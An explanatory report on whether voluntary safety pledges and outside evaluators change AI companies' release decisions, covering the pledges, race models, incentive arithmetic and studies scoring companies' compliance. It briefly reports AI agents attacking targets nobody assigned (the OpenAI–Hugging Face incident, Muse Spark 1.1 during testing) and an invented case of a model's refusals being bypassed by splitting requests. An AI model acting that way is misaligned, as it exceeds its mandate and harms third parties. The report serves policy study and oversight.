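# Do voluntary safety commitments and outside evaluators change AI companies' release decisions? The evidence so far

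## What counts as a changed release decision

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make about their own conduct without being legally required to. Since 2023 the largest developers have promised governments that they will test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and let external evaluators examine them. In 2024 sixteen companies also promised to hold a model back if they could not make it safe enough. These promises cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. External evaluators are organisations that test a company's models or review its safety practices. They include nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and government bodies, chiefly the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), both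 originally named "AI Safety Institute".

A promise or an outside evaluator changes a release decision when it leads a company to launch something different, at a different time, or to different people. Researchers have scored how far companies comply with their pledges, but a high score doesn't show influence, because a company can fully keep a promise to test its models and still release what it would have released anyway.

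### From training to launch

Testing starts inside the company, sometimes before training has finished. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual method, in which researchers give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a bioweapon or break into a corporate network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned.

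A model with dangerous abilities can still be an acceptable product if the company adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send, monitoring use, or limiting access. Evaluators want to know what the model could do if someone got around those safeguards. NIST, which houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

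External evaluators tend to get involved shortly before a model's release. Testing a model before it reaches customers or the public is called pre-deployment evaluation. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. By then the company has its own test results and, most likely, a launch date.

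Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the process to NPR as testing, then fixes, then more testing, before the developer decides whether to release. The evaluator reports its findings but does not make that decision. Many companies have set out in advance how they intend to decide in a published policy called a safety framework, which names the dangerous capabilities they test for and the capability thresholds at which they must add safeguards or halt.

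When a company launches a model, it publishes a system card, which reports its tests and safeguards. NPR found that these reports can give little detail about how the company reached its results. The company is also describing its own decision, and outsiders often have little other evidence.

### The forms a decision can take

A decision can only count as changed against a baseline, and the natural baseline is what the company was about to do. Measured against that plan, a release decision takes one of six forms:

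- Launch: the company releases the model on the date, to the customers and with the safeguards it had planned.
- Delay: it releases the model later than planned.
- Restrict: it gives the model to fewer people, or with fewer functions. Staged release, in which a small group gets the model first and access widens in steps, belongs here. Anthropic did this with its model Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had limited access to trusted partners such as big technology firms and banks, and had just added another 150 organisations.
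- Change: it retrains the model or adds a safeguard before letting it out.
- Withhold: it keeps the model in-house.
- Withdraw: it pulls a model that customers already have.

A release decision often combines several of these. A company that finds a weakness, spends three weeks fixing it and then launches to half its customers has delayed, changed and restricted the release.

The forms also differ in how visible they are to outsiders. Customers notice a restriction or a withdrawal at once, but a delay is visible only to people who knew the planned date, and a change only to people who knew the earlier version. The public may never learn of a withheld model. Any tally of known cases will therefore over-represent decisions that companies chose to disclose, and companies have better reasons to announce a delay that sounds responsible than to describe an embarrassing flaw they fixed shortly before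 launch.

A model's absence from the market doesn't prove that an evaluator stopped its release, either. NIST reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. Those models may just as well have been waiting for their launch dates.

### What the companies promised together

Four collective pledges matter most. OpenAI, a signatory, has posted the full text of the commitments that the White House brokered in July 2023. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the promises that sixteen companies made to the British and South Korean governments. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first testing agreements. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and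 Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the operative wording of the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Date | Pledge | On testing | On release | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | "internal and external red-teaming" for all major public releases within scope | A public report on each significant new model; no clause on delaying or stopping one | OpenAI |
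| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (16 companies) | Risk assessment before deployment, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate" | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if risks stay above the company's thresholds | AGORA |
| 29 August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute agreements (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Government access to major new models "prior to and following their public release" | Feedback on "potential safety improvements"; no stated power over the launch | NIST |
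| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI) | "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the company's controls | No layer of the Accord covers whether to release a model | The Western Journal |

The central promise of the 2023 commitments was red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The promise covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a developer that catches up with a rival without overtaking it can launch with no red-teaming and still comply. The companies also meant the commitments to lapse once regulation on the same issues came into force. A signatory that found something alarming could publish it and launch the next day without violating the commitments.

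Only the Seoul text contains a promise to stop. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed it in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. The promise binds only a company that has already concluded that its own model is too dangerous and that no safeguard will fix it. The company sets its own risk thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may also revise its approach if it publicly explains why, and companies have since rewritten their frameworks more than once.

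The American testing agreements work through advice. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its two older ones. NIST described one purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". A release changes under such an agreement only if the company takes the advice. Advice can influence releases in this way, but it leaves little public evidence.

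Under the Accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", meaning as the company intended, so weak controls that work as designed could still get a clean report. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, likens the Accord to the 2023 commitments, made when models were much weaker.

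According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the Accord's signers had since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines give outsiders something to check, but a company could meet both without changing a launch. Separately from the Accord, Anthropic announced in mid-September 2026 that it would give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement, NPR reported.

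In August 2026 the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, in as close to launch-ready a state as possible. The administration does not plan to publish the text of the agreement. Forlini (2026) reports that only a select group of companies will know the details, so nobody outside that group can check whether a company follows the terms.

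### Would the decision have differed?

A pledge or an outside evaluator changed a release decision if the company would have decided differently without it, with everything else the same. The order of events alone can't establish this. Suppose a company signs a pledge in May, admits an evaluator in September and postpones a launch in October. The pledge or the evaluator may have caused the delay, but so could a shortage of computing power, unfinished product work, a lawyer's warning or a phone call from a minister.

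Companies often promise what they already do, which makes it harder to tell whether a promise changed a decision. The Seoul signatories undertook to publish safety frameworks, but in the UK government's release on the summit, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, cited "the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". The Seoul promise cannot have caused a framework that already existed. Anthropic's models were also being tested before it signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 launch and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic's agreement with the American institute came two months after the launch. The pledges could still have an effect, because a public promise can make an existing practice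 harder to drop, but evidence for that would have to come from a time when the company wanted to drop it.

Counting only the changes that follow an evaluator's report can also understate evaluators' influence. A company that expects outside testers in February may fix the worst problems in January, so the testers find little and the launch goes ahead on schedule. This effect may be large, but companies and evaluators both have an interest in believing in it, so claims about it need evidence.

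The effects of pledges and evaluators also need to be assessed separately. A pledge may affect a release only by bringing in an evaluator, and evaluators may also be involved for reasons unrelated to any pledge. NIST presented the 2024 testing agreements as building on the 2023 commitments, which is a stated link between a pledge and outside testing but doesn't establish whether the testing changed a release.

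### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a pledge or an evaluator changed a release rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. That evidence can be sorted into four grades: the company's own statement, a record consistent with the claim, independent confirmation, and a comparison case.

In an invented example, a company called Larkfield plans to release a model called Heron to all its customers on 1 March. An external evaluator starts testing Heron on 10 February. On 20 February it reports that the model, which normally refuses to help attack power-station software, gives working help once a user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. Larkfield releases Heron on 22 March, three weeks late, with a new filter that reads whole conversations instead of single messages. Did the evaluator's report cause the delay and the filter?

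If the only support is a sentence in Heron's system card crediting the evaluator, the claim rests on Larkfield's word. The sentence may be true, but Larkfield benefits from it either way, because delaying a release for safety looks better than delaying it for lack of chips.

A fitting record means documents or dates that agree with the story and that Larkfield could not easily have arranged afterwards. For example, the evaluator's report is dated before the filter existed, and an earlier notice to customers lists 1 March as the launch date. This rules out a story invented afterwards but not a coincidence, since Larkfield's own testers might have found the same weakness on 12 February and started on the filter that week.

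Independent confirmation has to come from someone outside Larkfield who knows how the decision was made and can attest to its cause. For example, the evaluator might state that Larkfield had already approved the launch without the filter and reversed itself after reading the report. A retest showing that the filter works would not establish why Larkfield built it. The reliability of the confirmation also depends on the source's incentives and access to evidence. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported. An evaluator that depends on Larkfield for its next assignment is a more reliable source than Larkfield itself, but less reliable than a regulator with the power to demand the emails.

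A comparison case shows what happens without the pledge or evaluator. For example, Larkfield might have released a sister model the previous autumn, with the same weakness and no outside test, on time and without the filter. That would be direct evidence about the counterfactual, but only as good as the match between the two cases. If Larkfield hired a new head of security over the winter, she may explain the difference better than the evaluator does. A careless comparison can be weaker evidence than a well-placed witness, so the four grades are only a rough ranking.

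Each claim is graded separately. The evaluator may be able to confirm why Larkfield added the filter but know nothing about the three-week delay, in which case the company's word is still the only evidence for the delay. Whether Larkfield's pledge affected the release is another separate claim. If Larkfield's largest customer had insisted on an outside test before buying Heron, the evaluator changed the release without the pledge playing any part.

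## Why a company would keep or break a safety pledge

A company that promises outside testing before a release risks losing its place in the market, because a rival may launch while the tests are under way. Researchers have modelled this problem as a race since at least 2013, and their models help show when a company is likely to keep its promise.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions hold it back, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with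 probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams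 choose full safety. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%.

These results change with what teams know about each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes precautions in proportion to it, because a strong team can be careful and still win, while a weak team has to gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, precautions depend on the gap between the top two teams. The runner-up can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than that gap. The leader lowers its own safety level, s, just enough that trying to overtake isn't worthwhile for the runner-up, which happens when s equals the gap divided by e. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes almost no precautions.

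The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely, and the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A higher μ lowers the risk because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. It can also reverse the effect of adding teams. At μ = 4 and enmity e = 0.5, if teams know only their own capability, the risk is about 5% with two teams and 4% with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals.

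The result about knowledge suggests a drawback to outside evaluators publishing capability scores. The scores show each company how close its rivals are, and in this model that knowledge makes a company with a narrow lead less careful.

### How far the model carries over

The model has one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, whereas AI companies launch AI systems several times a year and can change their precautions each time. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. Many of the harms that safety pledges cover would hurt some firms more than others. If criminals use a company's AI system to break into a hospital's network, that company gets most of the lawsuits.

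*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race over many rounds. Safe developers spend resources on safety and advance at normal speed, while unsafe developers skip that spending, move faster and bear the risk of disaster themselves. Developers can therefore be tempted to cut corners even without a single winner-take-all finish. The paper reports that its results also hold when the damage spreads to others.

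The risk of a shared catastrophe may not deter any company from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when a disaster would hit every racer alike, it doesn't affect each racer's choice between moving first and waiting. This is plausible if a company expects its rival to build the same dangerous system anyway, but less so if the company's own precautions can lower the risk, as they can in Armstrong and colleagues' model whenever the careful team wins.

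*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines recent proposals for slowing down, using a model in which two firms continuously choose their development speed, from a complete pause to full speed. When the hazard is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level on safety cannot sustain a permanent slowdown in equilibrium if their choices depend only on the current state of the race. Faster safety research doesn't necessarily help, because racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

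Knowledge also has a different effect once firms can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews recent models, reports that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. A firm that can't see what its rival is building can't tell whether the rival is holding back too. An evaluator might avoid the problem in the 2013 model by confirming that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how far ahead or behind the rival is.

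Some researchers dispute that racing is rational. Many arguments for racing assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing leads opponents to race too and raises the risks for everyone, including the racer, and that the prize may be smaller than it looks. On this view, a company that breaks a pledge to stay ahead may be misjudging its own interests.

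People do seem prone to that sort of misjudgement. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all drove unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. Company directors may behave differently from the participants, but they also watch what their rivals do.

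### When keeping a pledge pays

A company that cares only about its profits keeps a costly pledge when

**chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from releasing early.**

In this example, Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, has promised to give an outside evaluator four weeks with every new model before launch. The figures are invented too. Skipping the test would let Larkfield launch four weeks sooner and make an extra $60 million. There is a 10% chance anyone would find out, in which case it would lose $200 million in cancelled contracts. The expected loss from breaking the promise is $20 million, which is less than the $60 million gain, so Larkfield breaks it.

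| What changes | Chance of being caught | Cost if caught | Expected cost | Gain from early release | Pledge kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $200m | $20m | $60m | No |
| Outside access: evaluators can see whether the test took place | 40% | $200m | $80m | $60m | Yes |
| Law: a regulator can fine the company | 10% | $700m | $70m | $60m | Yes |
| Coordination: rivals wait four weeks too | 10% | $200m | $20m | $15m | Yes |
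| Full outside access, but few consequences | 100% | $20m | $20m | $60m | No |

Giving outside evaluators access mainly raises the chance that a company is caught breaking its pledge, law raises the penalty, and coordination between companies reduces the gain from releasing early. These effects overlap somewhat, since a law can also require a company to keep records that make a breach easier to find.

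Because the first two terms are multiplied, a large increase in one has little effect if the other stays near zero. The last row shows this for a company whose evaluators see everything but whose customers don't care. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, making a similar point. She said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she named included measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The chance of being caught also depends on whether evaluators report what they see, which audit experiments in other industries have tested.

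A company that breaks a vague pledge is hard to catch. The Seoul signatories judge their own models against their own thresholds, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. Some safety frameworks also have competitor clauses, which let a company relax its requirements when a rival goes ahead without similar ones. A company may also rewrite its pledge before the pledge binds. Everyone can see the change, but it may hurt the company much less than a broken promise would.

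The condition also helps separate pledges that change decisions from pledges that companies keep without changing what they do. Sometimes a company gains nothing by releasing early, because the model is unfinished or an embarrassing failure would cost more than an extra month of sales would earn. It would then wait with or without a pledge. If a company thinks only of profit, a pledge changes its decision when early release would be profitable but the expected cost of breaking the promise is greater than the gain. Real directors may also keep a promise because they think they should, or break one because they are too confident in their own model.

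### What four weeks are worth

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they gain from launching early, but there is some evidence on how quickly a lead disappears. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single capabilities index. In July 2026, it found that GPT-4 had led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, had lasted barely three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the time of Epoch's analysis. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

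Suppose a company has a finished model that would lead for those seven weeks, until a rival's launch on a fixed date. A four-week test (20 business days) would shorten its lead to three weeks, a 57% reduction. A model that would have led for less than four weeks would never lead. The voluntary federal review, which can take up to 30 days, could have much the same effect.

This comparison probably overstates the loss. The seven weeks are per model, and the model that takes the lead next sometimes comes from the same company. A test can also run alongside other launch work, so a four-week test doesn't have to delay the release by four weeks. And customers don't all switch suppliers whenever a new model tops an index. Still, the short time each model spends in the lead shows that a company can't count on a rival being months behind.

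The sums at stake have also grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 1,300% to $16.3 billion, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Its annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to the company filing cited in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. If a delayed release set that growth back by a month, Anthropic would take in about $0.8 billion less each month until it caught up. This is only a rough estimate, because existing models and new sales contracts also drive growth.

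Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares, and in November it completed the largest stock-market debut on record. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares brought the total to $107.3 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Prothom Alo also reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027. With that much new money, Anthropic can easily survive a four-week wait. But its valuation depends on expected growth, and investors were already asking whether the company could keep growing as competition increased.

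### Reasons to wait

Customers sometimes want safer products. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that people won't use AI agents that don't follow their instructions, and that "trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). This demand gives companies a good reason to fix faults that customers notice. It gives them less reason to look for dangers to other people, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon, because paying customers may never encounter those dangers.

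Liability covers some of that gap, since victims who never bought the product may still be able to sue. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told AI companies that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds that amount. Anthropic warned in its own filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Liability therefore deters ordinary harms better than the extreme ones that many safety frameworks address.

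A good safety reputation also helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He adds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice partly to look like a good fit for Anthropic.

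A company that breaks a safety pledge can also lose staff. In 2024 several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading AI companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes their complaint that launch schedules were taking precedence over safety. Employees can also expose a broken pledge, because they know whether a promised test took place.

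In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories argued that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outpace people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The statement shows that some of the people closest to these decisions think their own employers are under pressure to keep up with competitors. It is not evidence that staff would walk out over a broken pledge, because they signed as individuals and addressed their request to the government.

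### The dispute over slowing down together

Amodei (2026) took up the same phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which was speeding up progress. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

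He also argued that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough to study. He accepted the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time, but only for 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

Amodei's plan would change more than one of the factors that determine whether a company keeps a pledge. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, raise the chance that a company is caught breaking its pledge. An agreement among companies in democratic countries would reduce what each gains by releasing early, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For companies that won't cooperate, he wanted regulation, which he called "the most effective method of pacing" in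 a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. The plan's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, would extend the agreement beyond democratic countries. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call for a coordinated approach, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. According to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace. He said Meta had delayed its Muse AI for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. If so, competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down alone.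 But the evidence that Meta delayed for safety and security is its own statement, and the delay may not have been enough. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that in early August Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a test by the evaluator Irregular.

Zuckerberg's position also seems in tension with an article he wrote in early August. According to Punto Informatico, it warned that a policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage US leadership in AI. If a month matters that much between countries, it probably matters between companies that are only weeks apart, so a company that waits alone has a lot to lose. He could reply that a company chooses when to delay, while a policy would delay every American developer at once but not their foreign rivals. That is a reasonable argument against a badly designed rule, but it doesn't show that companies will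 wait when they could lose ground by waiting.

The Trump administration objected more broadly. The president dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Sacks had already argued in August that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). After Amodei's essay, Sacks accused him of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. He wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

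Suspicion about Amodei's motives is fair, because his company would benefit from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. But his motives don't determine whether a company that waits alone loses ground. Sacks is right that nobody prevents a company from waiting, but that is consistent with a race model, in which each team is free to be careful and expects to lose ground if it is. Amodei's November essay went further and proposed legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also wants to keep existing liability law, but in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he denies that liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up".

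Companies that refuse to join can also weaken a shared slowdown. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) argues that one party's refusal dooms a coordinated effort, which is too strong as a general rule. If one of Larkfield's rivals won't wait, Larkfield's gain from early release rises from $15 million back towards $60 million, and it breaks its pledge unless evaluators or the law have raised the expected cost enough to outweigh that gain. The White House Accord, which Meta did sign, provides for outside auditors who could make a broken pledge more likely to be caught, but it doesn't reduce the gain from early release because it sets no common waiting period.

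China is the largest holdout. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government has rejected any slowdown and that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with the best American models. Amodei's response is to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and guarding models against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. How well this works depends on the size of the lead, because a four-week test uses up little of a one-year lead but nearly all of a one-month lead.

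## Studies that score companies against their pledges

The race models predict that companies will sometimes break promises that cost them money. Researchers have tried to check this by comparing what companies promised with what the companies can show they did. The most thorough of these studies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments and found public evidence for a little over half of what they had promised.

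### Turning eight promises into scores

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues counted evidence published up to 31 December 2024, so Apple had about five months to act and the others had at least 15.

The commitments are hard to score because they don't specify what would count as keeping them. One commits companies to "protecting children", which could mean many things. The researchers therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company gets 1 on an indicator if its own publications contain enough evidence that it did what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Its overall score is the percentage of indicators on which it gets 1.

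The researchers counted only material that the company itself had published. They read blog posts, system cards, technical reports and policies, then used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. A company could therefore score 0 on a commitment it had kept in private, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

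Two members of the research team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so many of the scores were judgement calls.

The companies promised, for example, a detailed red-teaming programme "drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases" within scope. To score this promise, Wang and colleagues looked for an organised effort to have outsiders attack the company's models. Four of the companies scored as follows:

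| Company | Public evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Launched the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts who help it assess risks | 1 |
| Salesforce | Reported two external exercises, but too vaguely to tell whether they were structured and organised | 0 |
| Adobe | Worked with outside security researchers, partly by paying for reports of flaws, but ran no dedicated red-teaming effort | 0 |
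| Palantir | None found | 0 |

Half of the 16 companies got the point. Microsoft and Amazon didn't, although both finished in the top six overall.

The point added 3.3 percentage points to OpenAI's score. But the promise covered all major releases, and having a network doesn't show that outsiders tested every one of them. It is even weaker evidence that OpenAI changed a model because of what they found.

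### Where the points came from

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points out of 30.

The overall average is given as 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the paper. The published version, from the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, has 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The 53.3% figure matches the full table of scores in the longer version, where the companies earned 256 of 480 possible points. The averages below are calculated from that table.

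| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% (17% without default points) |

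The watermarking score is high partly because half of the companies made no models that generate images or audio and therefore received all four points by default. The other half still averaged 84%.

Default points also explain a discrepancy in the paper's most quoted result, on the security of model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so a theft would in effect release the model without the company's decision. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, with 11 companies at zero, but its results section gives 22.9%. The second figure is higher because Palantir got all three points by default in the full table, as it doesn't develop frontier models. Without those points, the average is 17% and Palantir becomes the eleventh company at zero.

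No company earned full marks for weight security based on actual evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft came closest, with two points out of three. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

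A company could also earn a point while doing something that worked against the same promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, which made the scoring more consistent but more generous.

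Some companies assessed themselves even more generously. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, as evidence that it had kept the promise on outside reporting. It got no point because it didn't specify whether the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public model documentation as information sharing, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared information that wasn't already public.

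Very little of the overall score concerns release decisions, and none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed, restricted or changed a launch. The closest is probably whether a company gives its trust and safety teams enough resources and authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got that point, partly because they had built safety assessments into their process before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, both got 0 on it. Five of the 16 companies met another relevant indicator by reporting the results of adversarial tests used to judge whether a model is fit to deploy.

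A simpler check had produced similar findings. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, reporting to the public and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Her check relied on the companies' own replies. Like the other study, it could show what companies disclosed but not what they did internally.

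### The AI Safety Index

The White House study scores companies only once and covers nothing after 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on their safety practices in general, including many that they never promised to adopt.

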